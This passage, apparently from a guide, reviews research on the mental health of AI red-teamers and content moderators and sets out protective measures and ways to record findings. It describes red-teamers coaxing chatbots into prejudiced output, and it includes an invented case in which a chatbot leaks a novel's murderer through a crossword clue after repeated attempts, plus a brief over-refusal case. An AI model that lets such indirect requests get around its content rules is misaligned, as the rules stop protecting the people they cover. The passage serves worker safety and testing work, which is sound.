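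Zhang and colleagues report poor sleep, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance (constant alertness to danger) among content workers in general. Pendse and colleagues cite the study when they write that red-teamers suffer from these symptoms, but its nine red-teamers are too few to support a separate claim about them. The literature is also less independent than the number of papers suggests, because Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote both papers and the essay by Gillespie and colleagues, which Pendse and colleagues also cite.

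The study may also understate the harm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may over-represent people who had coped well enough to stay in the job. Only five of the nine red-teamers used professional support, compared with 72% of the whole sample, but they didn't necessarily need it less. One interviewee didn't feel affected enough to attend sessions, while another said the sessions weren't open to vendors' staff. Red-teaming was also a new and mostly part-time role in 2023. Some red-teamers were already nervous about a growing workload, and one said their team was always overbooked.

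Distress can also affect the quality of the results. One interviewee said that becoming hardened to harmful content could cloud a person's judgement. A tester in that state may seem to be coping well while underrating the severity of what they find.

### One session, measured before and after

The most careful measurements come from *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a South Korean study of 20 people who had attended universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans look down on these universities, and there is a derogatory word for them, *jibangdae*. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express prejudice against people like themselves. They succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts.

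Participants filled in questionnaires immediately before and after the task. In the table, the effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the task had no effect. The last two effect sizes are calculated from the published test results.

| What the scale measured | Change | Effect size | p-value |
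|---|---|---|---|
| Distress at that moment | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Awareness of being stereotyped | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive feelings | No clear change | 0.08 | 0.708 |

The rises in distress and negative feelings are convincing for a study of this size, but an effect size doesn't show how upset people became. Distress was measured from 0 to 100, and a five-point rise would count as a large effect if nearly everyone's score rose by a similar amount. The fall in regard for the group is less certain, because when researchers test six scales, one result this close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 could easily be luck. Within that scale, participants felt less worthy as members of their group and thought others valued it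 less. Their own opinion of the group and its importance to their identity showed no clear change.

Kim and colleagues suggest that participants may have protected their personal self-esteem, perhaps by seeing their pain as a contribution to others. That's possible, but the study was too small to show that self-esteem held steady. If the true effect size were 0.27, a study of 20 people would fail to detect it about four times in five.

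Five participants reacted so badly that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame, and a sense that their future might not turn out well. One person accepted the chatbot's discriminatory statements instead of contesting them. Another said it felt as though the whole world was speaking, because the model had learned from everybody. A single bigoted person's opinion would be easier to dismiss.

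Some of the distress didn't depend on seeing harmful output. One participant's attacks all failed, but they still felt ashamed of having to steer the chatbot towards saying that people like them were inferior. Another felt guilty about writing discriminatory prompts and inventing experiences to make them work. These accounts are among the best evidence for Pendse and colleagues' argument, because the discomfort came from making the requests. Others were relieved when an attack failed, because they felt the chatbot had taken their side.

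The session also had benefits. Fourteen of the 20 participants wanted more than 45 minutes, and most were willing to take part again. They were proud of their successful attacks, felt that their experience had become a kind of expertise, and said that they now trusted chatbots less readily. Some had rarely been able to talk openly about educational prejudice before. Participants often felt pride and pain together, and one said their attack had succeeded so well that it made them angry.

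The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effects of attacking the chatbot from those of reading its replies or spending 45 minutes thinking about discrimination. It also had no later follow-up. Participants had access to free counselling for a week, and none reported lasting distress, but contacting everyone again after three months would have given stronger evidence. The researchers had also excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and a counselling psychologist helped run the safety measures. A commercial campaign without these precautions might do more harm.

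The results apply most directly to people who test for prejudice against their own group. They may also be relevant to a suicide survivor who tests how a chatbot handles self-harm. They are much less informative about a chemist who reads failed synthesis instructions or a hacker who looks for software flaws.

### Crowdworkers who enjoyed the task

The most reassuring evidence comes from Anthropic's early crowdworkers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) reports that 324 workers, all in the United States, made almost 39,000 attacks on text-only chatbots. At each turn, they picked the more harmful of two replies, and at the end of the conversation they rated their success from 0 to 4. The researchers worried about harming the workers, so they consulted trust and safety professionals, warned the workers about sensitive content, and encouraged them to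 choose topics they could tolerate.

The researchers also surveyed the workers and collected informal feedback. They report that the workers enjoyed the task, had no significant negative emotions, and felt motivated by the aim of making AI less harmful. This shows that red-teaming doesn't have to be miserable. It probably helped that the workers could choose their topics and that most conversations had no more than four turns.

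Self-selection limits what the finding can show. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, around 620 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. Workers who disliked the task could stop, so those who did the most probably minded it least. Only 115 of the 324 completed a separate questionnaire about their age and background, and optional surveys about well-being can miss people in the same way. Ganguli and colleagues worked at the company that ran the exercise, and some workers may have hoped for more tasks.

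Most participants in the Korean study were positive about the experience and wanted to continue, yet their distress had risen. An organiser who asked only whether they enjoyed the work would have missed this.

A specialist hired today may have less freedom than those crowdworkers, because someone contracted to test a model on sexual violence or suicide can't choose a more comfortable topic. The models of 2022 were also smaller and less capable, and they produced no images. The finding is therefore most relevant to short, voluntary text tasks in which people can avoid what upsets them.

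### What moderators' health can tell us

Content moderators are the obvious comparison for red-teamers, and more researchers have studied them. Even so, *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) notes that only a few recent studies have tried to measure or improve moderators' well-being, and that there is little agreement on what to measure.

Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, found that 34.6% of 188 moderators had moderate to severe distress, and that 53% scored above the threshold that separates clinical from non-clinical groups. These figures are high, but Pendse and colleagues misquote the study as finding moderate to severe distress in 93.1%. In the study, 6.9% of moderators scored in the healthy range, and the other 93.1% includes people with low or mild distress.

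Spence and colleagues recruited anonymously through professional networks and social media, which may have attracted people who were already struggling. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, later repeated the survey among moderators at one international company. The sample was 160 people, according to Middlesex University's *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content*. Just over a quarter had moderate to severe distress. A quarter had low well-being according to the paper, but a third did according to the university. The rate of distress was lower than in the first survey, which may be because the first sample was unusual, this company treated its staff better, or employees were more guarded in a survey that reached them through work.

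Gauthier and colleagues found probable PTSD in 25.9% and probable depression in 48.5% of their 166 moderators, who worked for contractors in countries including India and the Philippines. The paper's higher PTSD figure of 47.8% applies only to the 90 people who had experienced trauma.

Their smaller US study compared 19 moderators with 26 people who labelled data or worked in technology support and didn't expect to see distressing material. On a questionnaire, five of the moderators (26.3%) had probable PTSD, but trained interviewers found PTSD in only one of them (5.3%). The questionnaire also flagged 15.4% of the comparison group, none of whom had PTSD according to the interviews. A survey that relies on questionnaires and has no comparison group can therefore overstate a job's danger.

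Interviewers, however, rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as clearly more severe than the comparison group's, and the moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. The groups were so small that this ratio depends on a handful of people, and the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

The studies disagree about how much the amount of exposure matters. Spence and colleagues found more distress among moderators who saw upsetting content daily than among those who saw it less than once a month, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and feeling bad about taking breaks. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, hours of distressing content per day had no clear relationship with PTSD or depression. Negative thoughts, ongoing stress and avoidant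 coping predicted symptoms better, including at a three-month follow-up in the US study.

The studies give organisers good reason to look at workload, management and isolation as well as content, but they don't show that exposure is harmless in a good workplace. Distressed people may find their colleagues less supportive, and negative thoughts are part of depression, so it isn't surprising that negative thoughts and depression go together. Hours of exposure are also a crude measure, since ten minutes of video showing a child being abused could affect someone more than a whole day of insults.

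Findings about moderators apply best to people who grade large amounts of harmful output full-time, and less well to a specialist who works a few hours a week. Moderators may also see real victims, while red-teamers usually see material invented by a model. Knowing that it is invented might make it easier to bear, but the virtual-reality experiment suggests that this won't always help. Moderation studies also can't measure any guilt red-teamers feel about having produced the material. Red-teamers' rates of illness could therefore be higher or lower than moderators'.

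### Women in India who review abuse for AI training

Most of these studies reached only people willing to fill in a questionnaire. *In the end, you feel blank* (The Guardian, February 2026) described women in India who spend hours watching abusive content to train AI systems. It reported emotional numbness followed by delayed psychological effects. Of eight data-annotation and moderation companies the newspaper contacted, only two said they provided psychological support.

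The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI*, which draws on the same report and other coverage, mentions disrupted sleep and strained relationships. It says strict confidentiality agreements often stop the women from talking to friends or family about what they see. Many work remotely, so they may have no colleagues nearby to talk to either.

Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who leads a project on workers in AI, told the Guardian that she had not yet seen evidence that any moderators escape psychological harm. She compared the risk to that of any lethal industry. Her first claim is hard to reconcile with the surveys, since nearly half of Spence and colleagues' respondents scored below the clinical threshold. But harm can fall short of a clinical diagnosis, and surveys recruited through English-speaking professional networks would probably miss many of the women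 in the Guardian article.

Journalism of this kind can show how bad conditions may become but not how common they are. The comparison with red-teaming is closest where a developer sends bulk testing or grading to low-paid contractors. A well-paid expert who chooses a short project has far more control, though strict secrecy could isolate either kind of worker.

### How many testers come to harm

Nobody knows what share of red-teamers become ill, or even how many people do the work. Zhang and colleagues surveyed only nine red-teamers. In the Korean study, five of the 20 participants had worrying reactions, but with so few people the true rate among similar people could plausibly be from about 9% to 49%. Those reactions happened during or just after one session and were not diagnoses.

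Selection could bias these figures in either direction. People who leave because the work made them ill are missing from surveys of current staff, and confidentiality agreements may keep others quiet. But people who have suffered may be especially keen to answer a survey about mental health. Kim and colleagues chose participants who had already felt hurt by the stereotype, which could raise the rate, and excluded those with signs of trauma, which could lower it.

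The biggest gap in the evidence concerns long-term effects. Gauthier and colleagues followed their US participants for three months. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* covers 18 months, but its participants were moderators using a psychological support programme, so it can't show what happens to red-teamers without one. Guilt and intrusive memories may fade within a week, or may surface long after a contract ends, when the developer has no reason to ask about them.

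Developers could learn more about how the work affects testers without exposing anyone to extra material. They already know what each tester works on and for how long, and could pay an independent research group to contact testers, with their consent, before a campaign and again three, six and twelve months after it. The group would need to include people who left early, and to compare testers on distressing topics with testers on dull ones. Developers would also have to let the group publish the results, because a company that kept bad results secret would leave other testers exposed to the same harm.

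## Limiting exposure and supporting the specialists

Organisers who have to start testing soon can't wait for long-term studies of testers' health, and the evidence for the protective measures available now varies widely. Researchers have run experiments on blurring images or showing them in grey, but with content moderators and online workers rather than red-teamers. For most other measures, the best evidence is a survey, the experience of another profession, or common sense. Many require so little that they are worth adopting anyway, as long as nobody treats them as proof that the testers are safe.

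Many of the ideas come from Pendse and colleagues, who looked at how actors, therapists, war photographers and moderators protect themselves and adapted those habits for red-teaming. The adaptations, such as routines from the theatre, are sensible, but the researchers didn't test them on red-teamers.

### Consent and the right to decline

The organiser should ask testers to consent to each category of disturbing content separately rather than rely on a general warning, because someone may cope well with racist insults but not with anything about suicide. For each category, testers need to know whether the material is text, images, sound or video, whether they have to write the requests or only grade the replies, and roughly how many hours the work will take. They can then accept the category, refuse it, or accept it only as text.

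Kim and colleagues asked for consent more than once in their study of Koreans who faced prejudice over their universities. The recruitment notice warned of offensive content, and applicants agreed explicitly before they enrolled. At the start of the session, the researchers explained the form aloud and asked everyone to confirm. Asking again makes sense because people easily agree to something that is weeks away.

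Participants could also stop at any time and still receive full payment. One of the 20 stopped ten minutes early. A longer campaign can offer equivalent protection by guaranteeing testers their hours and giving them other work when they decline a category. The organiser must then pay for a reserve tester for each difficult topic, but consent means little if refusing costs a contractor a week's income. The argument for this measure is ethical and doesn't depend on showing that it improves anyone's health.

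Practice seems to vary. *Locating Risk* (2025) reports interviews with 23 people in universities and industry who design content tasks for crowdworkers, a category that includes red-teaming. These designers had no standard procedure or clear guidance for warnings and consent. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) describes the conflicting interests behind this. Crowdworkers want clear information and a say in what they view. Task designers fear that a detailed warning will put people off or harm the data. The platforms that host the tasks want to protect workers, limit their own legal liability and satisfy their clients.

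The designers reasonably worry about the data, because if everyone who finds racist jokes upsetting declines to grade them, the remaining graders may be too lenient. An organiser can deal with this by recruiting extra people from the affected group and recording how many testers decline each category.

Warnings can also serve the company more than the worker. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, cite a 2020 report by The Verge that YouTube's moderators had to sign a statement acknowledging that the job can cause PTSD. Such a signature may help an employer in court, but it gives the worker no more control. A tester who receives such a form should ask what happens if they decline an item.

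### Screening and preparation

Kim and colleagues screened applicants with the Korean version of the Impact of Event Scale-Revised, a questionnaire about symptoms of trauma. They excluded anyone who reported any of several symptoms, including disturbed sleep, emotional numbness and hypervigilance. Seven of the 117 people who expressed interest met this criterion, and the researchers gave them information about counselling.

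It is hard to tell how much the screening helped, because the study had no unscreened group for comparison. Five of the 20 participants still had worrying reactions. Strict screening may also exclude valuable testers, such as a suicide survivor who still sleeps badly. Questionnaires flag many people who don't have the illness, as the studies of moderators showed.

An organiser can reduce these problems by using screening to match specialists with topics rather than to reject them. Many countries restrict the health questions an employer may ask, so an independent clinician should do the screening and pass on only a recommendation, such as "text only" or "no self-harm material". Age is a poor substitute for individual screening. Das and colleagues relay a clinician's suggestion that moderators under 25 may be more vulnerable. The younger participants in their own experiment were no more sensitive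 than the rest, but there were too few of them to settle the question.

Preparation should cover the tools as well as the content. Kim and colleagues gave participants a 20-minute introduction and a set of prompt templates. Participants who found the task more frustrating had larger increases in negative feelings (correlation 0.54). Better instructions might therefore reduce testers' distress somewhat, although a session that goes badly could cause both the frustration and the negative feelings.

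Pendse and colleagues recommend that red-teamers adopt several practices used by war photographers. The photographers prepare by asking colleagues what similar material was like to look at, and by imagining themselves coping well. Some use a small ritual before viewing, such as imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. They also learn their own warning signs, which include changes in behaviour or emotions, doubts about the purpose of the work, and physical symptoms. One person may start drinking more, while another misses deadlines or feels sick. The list of warning signs seems the most useful part, because a tester can share it with a trusted colleague who may notice a change first.

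### Showing people less: an exposure budget

The surest way to reduce exposure is to give people less to review, and software can remove duplicates, failed outputs, and cases too clear to need human judgment before grading begins. Ahmad and colleagues expect better automation to reduce the time people spend on undesirable content. Workers appear to value such tools. Respondents to Zhang and colleagues' survey of content workers rated the usefulness of automatic verification at 3.9 out of 5, but about a third had no access to it.

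An organiser can estimate exposure in advance with simple arithmetic. Suppose a company has 2,400 graphic images to grade, each takes four minutes, and nobody may grade for more than two hours a day. The grading would take 160 hours, or at least 80 person-days.

| Task | Images | Hours | Person-days at two hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade everything | 2,400 | 160 | 80 |
| Grade what remains after software removes 60% | 960 | 64 | 32 |
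| Check 5% of the removed images | 72 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Total with pre-sorting | 1,032 | 68.8 | 34.4 |

Eight graders would need ten working days to grade everything, but fewer than five with pre-sorting. The people who check the removed images should choose them at random, because checking only those that look suspicious would give a misleading error rate.

A check of 72 images is rather small. Even if the software handled all 72 correctly, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 4%, which would mean nearly 60 mistakes among the 1,440 removed images. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, the company would have to check about 300 images and find no errors. That takes 20 hours and raises the total to 84 hours, little more than half of the original 160. The extra checking is probably worthwhile for weapons or suicide, but it isn't for mild bad language.

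The budget should count viewings, not images. If two people independently grade each of the remaining 960 images, the total rises to almost 133 hours. The budget should also include the time of the testers who produced the images, because they have already seen them once.

Limiting hours also doesn't limit how disturbing the work is. Software tends to remove the easy cases, so the remaining images may be more disturbing or harder to judge. Pendse and colleagues raise a similar concern that automated red-teaming may leave people to produce the strangest and most upsetting material, because the software's training data contains little of it. A two-hour cap allows 30 images a day at four minutes each. The company could also cap the worst category at, say, ten images a day and fill the rest of the session with milder items.

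### Text first, then blur, greyscale and sound

Graders can often decide what to do with an image from the request and a written description, without opening it. Das and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderators could sometimes reach a decision from the text alone. The evidence that not viewing images protects people is indirect. In the virtual-reality experiment described earlier, participants found it less stressful to give shocks to a woman who communicated only by text. An automatically written description can be wrong, so somebody still has to open the image when the decision depends on detail.

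For images that people do have to view, Das and colleagues tested six screen designs on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker classified three sexual, three violent and three harmless images. Two designs blurred the images permanently. In three others, workers could change the blur, one with a slider, one by clicking to reveal a small area permanently, and one by hovering with the mouse to reveal a small area briefly. The sixth had no blur.

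| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur | Workers who thought the job would drain them emotionally |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium fixed blur | 11.5 percentage points lower | 30% |
| Strong fixed blur | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Click to reveal | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Hover to reveal | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

Accuracy with the three adjustable designs did not differ significantly from accuracy with unblurred images, and no design significantly changed how long the work took. Overall emotional exhaustion was significantly lower with hovering than without any blur. Clicking seemed to annoy people, perhaps because they had to do so much of it. The slider increased positive feelings, but none of the adjustable designs reduced negative ones.

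Das and colleagues recommend hovering. Their evidence on accuracy and speed is fairly good, but their evidence on health is weak. Workers answered the exhaustion questions by imagining doing the job every day, after a task of nine images that took about 14 minutes. The design may become tiresome over hundreds of images, even if it seems restful at first.

Google tested similar ideas on its own moderators, who reviewed real material. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, compared two weeks of ordinary images with two weeks of greyscale images for 76 moderators, and with two weeks of blurred images for 37. Greyscale increased positive feelings and blur reduced them, but neither clearly changed negative feelings. Das and colleagues report that the moderators still flagged the most violent images effectively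 in greyscale. Blur frustrated them even though they could hover to see the original image, so a hover control doesn't guarantee that people will like the tool.

Everyone in Google's trial saw the ordinary images first and may have expected the altered ones to be easier to view. The blur group was also too small to reveal a modest effect on negative feelings. Expectations may also have affected the results of *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), in which average distress was 3.38 for the original images and 2.30 for the blurred versions. If people saw both versions, they could have guessed which were supposed to upset them less. Blurring made the images much harder to interpret, too.

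In the most careful test so far, reported in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 309 online participants to view 32 images, most of them disturbing, in their original form, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. Participants judged whether each image broke rules modelled on Facebook's, then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind. Anxiety and negative feelings rose by about the same amount in all three groups, and neither filter reduced the number of unwanted memories or made them less distressing.

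Participants who saw blurred images reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the missing details. This may explain why blurring didn't help them, although the study wasn't designed to prove it. A red-teamer would probably find the details easier to imagine, because they wrote the request that produced the image.

In a second experiment, 365 participants chose their own format. Only 14% picked blur and 16% greyscale, and neither reduced the harm. This result is weaker because people who chose a filter may already have been more easily upset. The experiments can't establish whether the filters reduce harm for full-time workers, because most participants weren't moderators and the full procedure in the first experiment took about 35 minutes. They also can't show how the filters affect accuracy, because the researchers excluded people who misjudged too many images.

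Organisers shouldn't impose a fixed blur on images, because it makes grading worse and has no reliable benefit. Greyscale and a blur that lifts on hover are reasonable options for testers who want them, but 30 greyscale images should still count as 30 images towards the exposure limit.

Sound has had less attention. Moderators describe media as much more upsetting with the sound on, according to research that Pendse and colleagues cite. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, respondents rated speed controls for video and audio the most useful tools, at 4.1 out of 5. More than a quarter of those who could turn off the audio never did. Testers can't simply mute a voice assistant, because its tone may be part of the failure, but they can read a transcript first and then listen only to the passages where tone matters.

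Text can be softened too. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a tool that modifies hateful writing before a moderator reads it. This could help someone sorting reports by topic, but a grader judging how harmful a reply is needs the original words.

### Time caps, rotation and separate accounts

The two-hour cap in the invented budget is a judgement, not a scientific limit. Zhang and colleagues found that people who worked with harmful content in longer stretches slept worse, which is a reason to divide the two hours into shorter sessions with other paid work in between. Their survey can't show whether a safe limit exists or what it would be. The software should close the queue when the time is up, because a tester absorbed in an attack is unlikely to keep track of time.

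War photographers sometimes compare disturbing material to radiation, and monitor their exposure as a hospital radiographer would. The comparison is a useful reminder to keep records, but it can mislead because two people can react very differently to the same hour of work. Studies of moderators have also produced conflicting results on how much the amount of exposure matters, so a tester who is struggling should be able to stop, even after ten minutes.

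Pendse and colleagues suggest that red team leaders vary the projects they give people. They cite advice that social workers should have varied cases, so that they use all their skills and don't feel that their work is futile. But rotation spreads exposure over more people without reducing the total, and for biological weapons it also means that more people see dangerous information. A suicide specialist may have no other topic to move to, but can still alternate between writing requests, grading, and helping to write the instructions.

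Having different people write and run the prompts may ease guilt. One red-teamer in Zhang and colleagues' study found it reassuring to work from a prepared list, although someone still has to write that list. Some testers enjoy inventing attacks, so teams should ask them which arrangement they prefer.

Actors use a separate physical space to help them leave a character behind. Many red-teamers work from home, so Pendse and colleagues suggest separate computer profiles and chat applications for adversarial work instead. They have no evidence that this protects mental health, but it does keep violent prompts out of a tester's personal chat history and give the developer a clear list of accounts to exempt from automatic bans.

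The material can also affect people near the specialist, whether in the office or at home. One person interviewed by Zhang and colleagues was shocked by what was on coworkers' screens when walking past them in the office. At home, the same person worried about passing the distress on to family, and compared this to second-hand smoke. Privacy screens and a closed room solve the problem in the office. For home workers, the organiser needs to ask who else, especially children, might see or hear the material.

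Somebody should also watch testers for signs of distress during the work. In Kim and colleagues' study, researchers with training in counselling psychology did this over a video call and could end the session. That is expensive for a large team. Having a campaign lead check in between sessions costs less, but the lead may miss testers who hide distress well.

### Stepping out of the role

Pendse and colleagues recommend that red-teamers adopt two practices actors use after a session. De-roling means reminding yourself who you are apart from the character. Debriefing means talking with others about what it was like to play the part. A red-teamer who has spent an hour writing as a racist might think of the character as a coworker, close the adversarial account, and go for a walk. Later, the team can discuss which attacks worked and how it felt when they did.

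Debriefing is meant to reassure testers that a successful attack doesn't reveal anything bad about them. It is worth trying because some participants in the Korean study described this kind of guilt. However, nobody should have to describe the worst thing they saw, and some moderators have told researchers that they would rather leave work at work. Debriefing should therefore be optional and take place in paid time, and managers who assess performance shouldn't attend.

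After the task, Kim and colleagues offered participants a five-minute breathing exercise, then interviewed them for 30 to 60 minutes and debriefed them. They explained that discomfort was a normal reaction and gave participants details of free counselling. Their study can't show whether any of this helped, because participants completed the last questionnaires before the breathing exercise. Future researchers could learn more with very little extra effort by repeating the questionnaires at the end of the session and again a week later.

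Some people recommend playing Tetris straight after seeing something disturbing, on the theory that a visually demanding game competes with the image for attention and makes it less likely to stick. Zhang and colleagues list Tetris among the measures that earlier researchers have explored, but didn't test it themselves. One of their interviewees, who red-teamed only occasionally, was happy with Tetris or a walk, and thought the game should probably be compulsory for anyone moderating for six and a half hours a day. That opinion isn't evidence that Tetris works. The game is cheap and pleasant enough to offer, but an organiser who used it to justify longer shifts would be risking workers' health.

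Testers also benefit from knowing what their work achieved. Moderators told researchers that they felt most motivated when they learned they had helped save someone, but they rarely found out because investigations were confidential. Developers have less reason to withhold this feedback, since they can tell a tester that a finding led to a new safeguard without giving many details. Pendse and colleagues also suggest occasional reminders of the creative and useful things people make with AI, since red-teamers mostly see its worst output. This may help some testers, but others could find it patronising.

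### Counselling and follow-up

Companies mention counselling more readily than any other kind of support. Respondents to Zhang and colleagues' survey rated professional support at 3.9 out of 5, about the same as keeping a journal or doing something distracting, and slightly below disconnecting from work, at 4.1. Interviewees wanted different things from counselling. One valued group therapy because colleagues turned out to have similar experiences, while another considered the sessions a waste because they weren't allowed to discuss problems outside work.

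Pendse and colleagues cite a study in which moderators were less distressed if they talked to colleagues and if mental health services were available. Moderators who used the services were not significantly less distressed, but people who seek help are often in a worse state to begin with, so this doesn't show that counselling fails. The findings suggest that organisers should make time for colleagues to talk, and not assume that a counsellor's phone number is enough.

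Some moderators avoid counsellors for fear of traumatising them, and others fear that the counsellor will report to their employer. A good arrangement therefore uses an outside provider with experience of this kind of work, who sends invoices without names and explains any legal limits on confidentiality at the start. Pendse and colleagues also recommend paying current and former moderators to act as peer supporters. Newsrooms have a comparable role for a staff member who understands the culture and can direct journalists to help.

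Organisers should check that there are enough counsellors. Das and colleagues cite a 2019 Washington Post report that five counsellors supported roughly 450 moderators in Austin, Texas. If every moderator had wanted half an hour a week, each counsellor would have spent 45 hours a week in sessions. An employer with that ratio can truthfully claim to provide counselling only because most people won't ask for it.

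Support should continue after the contract ends. Kim and colleagues provided contact details for free counselling for one week, which may be adequate after a single 45-minute task. A week would be too short after a month of testing sexual violence, because nobody knows how long symptoms take to appear. A developer could pay in advance for a year of access to counselling and have the provider, not the company, contact each tester after one month and again after three. Nobody has trialled this schedule either, but without it, freelancers who become ill later would have to find and pay for help themselves, and might believe that their confidentiality agreement forbids them from explaining why they need it.

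### The AURA framework

Zhang and colleagues combined many of these measures in a framework called AURA ("amplifying understanding, resilience, and awareness"), which has eight recommendations in four parts.

| Part | Recommendations | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Inform applicants about the psychological effects; train workers at the start and throughout | Describe the types of content in the job advert |
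| Tooling | Let people adjust tools to their own sensitivities; keep improving the tools in response to feedback | Show one image at a time |
| Adaptive wellness | Offer flexible support; help colleagues to form strong relationships | Pay for optional team lunches |
| Retention | Show workers the good that their work does; create clear career paths | Send a newsletter about the team's contribution to safety |

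The researchers developed the framework from their survey and interviews, then presented it to 14 content workers in two workshops. The participants supported its four parts and didn't propose any additional recommendations. Their approval shows that the framework makes sense to people who know the work, but the researchers didn't test whether it improves anyone's health. Most participants were moderators or had similar jobs, so the framework may miss needs specific to red-teaming.

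AURA's main strength is that it covers the whole job. An organiser who thinks only about disturbing images might overlook a vague job advert, a faulty tool, or a lack of promotion prospects. One workshop participant pointed out that struggling with broken software makes gruesome material harder to bear. The section on careers matters a great deal for someone who does this work all year, but less for a toxicologist who joins a campaign for three days.

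Some of the examples, such as team lunches and a craft table, are rather slight and won't help people who have no time for them. Several participants made a similar point. One said they would probably skip a career event because it would use up their assigned production hours. In response, the researchers added that employers should set aside time for career development at least once a month.

### What companies promise and what workers report

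Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, acknowledge that red-teaming can cause psychological harm, and call mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent "crucial". Their paper is more candid than many company documents, but it doesn't specify how many counselling sessions a tester gets, who qualifies, or how long the support lasts.

Workers report that they cannot always use the services that exist for them. All the respondents in Zhang and colleagues' survey reported access to professional support, yet one of their interviewees said that the well-being sessions were not for vendors' staff. Meta says that its moderators can blur images or turn them grey. According to Lewitzka and colleagues, the company gives little detail about how or when moderators can do this, and a recent survey of moderators found that access to such tools varied.

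These accounts concern different companies and years, and most are about moderators, so they can't show that any particular AI developer has broken a promise. Some workers are satisfied with the support they get. Still, a reviewer shouldn't accept a list of benefits as evidence that testers receive them.

Production targets are a common reason support fails. Many of Zhang and colleagues' participants felt pressure to work long hours because employers measured the time they worked or the amount they reviewed. One was told to keep viewing content on days when there wasn't enough of it. Lewitzka and colleagues cite an estimate that moderators assess about 700 to 2,000 items a day. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, that leaves 14 to 41 seconds per item.

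A target can just as easily undermine a cap in the hypothetical budget. Two hours a day is enough for 30 images at four minutes each. If a manager expects 40, graders must either spend only three minutes on each image or work an extra 40 minutes, perhaps without telling anyone. Managers should therefore base the target on the budget and count breaks, debriefing and counselling as time worked. Accuracy targets need care too, because some moderators find constant measurement of their accuracy as stressful as a quota.

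Contractors often have the least protection. Pendse and colleagues relay the case of a moderator who lacked adequate health insurance and had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see a psychiatrist. A developer can prevent this by requiring its vendors to give contractors the same counselling, caps on exposure and right to decline as its own staff, and by paying for these protections. If the developer doesn't pay, the vendor has to take the cost out of its profit or its workers' wages.

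A reviewer can check whether these arrangements work by asking the counselling provider what share of testers used the service and how long they waited. The figures should cover a group large enough that managers can't identify individuals. The reviewer can also privately ask several testers when they last declined an item and whether they were offered as much work as usual the following week.

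## Recording and grading a finding

After a session, other people use the tester's report to judge whether the model failed, how badly, and whether somebody has already reported the same thing. A poor record wastes their time. It can also undo some of the protection described above, because a colleague may have to generate the disturbing material again to find out what happened.

### What a usable record holds

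A harmless, invented example shows what a record needs. A publisher runs a chatbot that discusses its new crime novel. The content policy forbids revealing the murderer to readers who haven't said they have finished the book. A tester asks for a crossword clue to the murderer's name and then for the answer, and the chatbot gives both.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conversation | All six messages, unedited and in order |
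| Version and settings | Test version of 3 March, chat window, default settings, filters on |
| Rule | Don't reveal the murderer to a reader who hasn't finished the book |
| Result | The chatbot wrote a clue, then named the lighthouse keeper |
| Severity and reason | 3 out of 4, because it named the murderer outright, though only when pressed |
| Tries | Succeeded on the fifth; the first four asked directly |
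| Reproduction | Not yet attempted |

Graders need to see the whole conversation because an early message can change the verdict. If the tester began by saying they had finished the book, the chatbot was right to answer, but a grader who saw only the last two messages would wrongly record a failure.

A language model's output is partly random, so the same request can produce different replies. A setting called temperature controls how random they are, and the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) can greatly change its behaviour. If the report omits these details, an engineer who can't reproduce a finding won't know whether the developer has fixed the problem, the tester got a rare reply by chance, or the engineer and tester used different settings.

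Ahmad and colleagues expect records to need more detail as testers move on to longer conversations, new types of media and tools. An agent's failure may be something it did, such as deleting a file, rather than something it wrote, so the record needs to include a log of its actions.

### From report to verdict

A member of the publisher's staff repeats the conversation 20 times with the same version and settings. The chatbot names the lighthouse keeper seven times, names an innocent character four times, and declines nine times. The failure is therefore real and happens about 35% of the time. With only 20 repeats, though, the true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 59%. At 35%, a reader who tried three times would have a 73% chance of spoiling the book.

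Even if none of the repeats had worked, the publisher should have kept the report and marked it as unreproduced. If a failure occurs in 14% of attempts, about one in every 20 checks will miss it, even with 20 repeats per check. When the material is disturbing, software can run the repeats, and a person needs to read only a few of the replies.

The publisher then looks for duplicates. Another tester got the name through an acrostic poem, and a third used a crossword clue in Spanish. One repair would probably fix all three, so the publisher counts them as one weakness with three reports. It keeps each conversation because the repair might work in English but not in Spanish. A fourth report describes the chatbot refusing to discuss the murderer with someone who had finished the book. This involves the same secret but is an over-refusal, so it needs a different repair.

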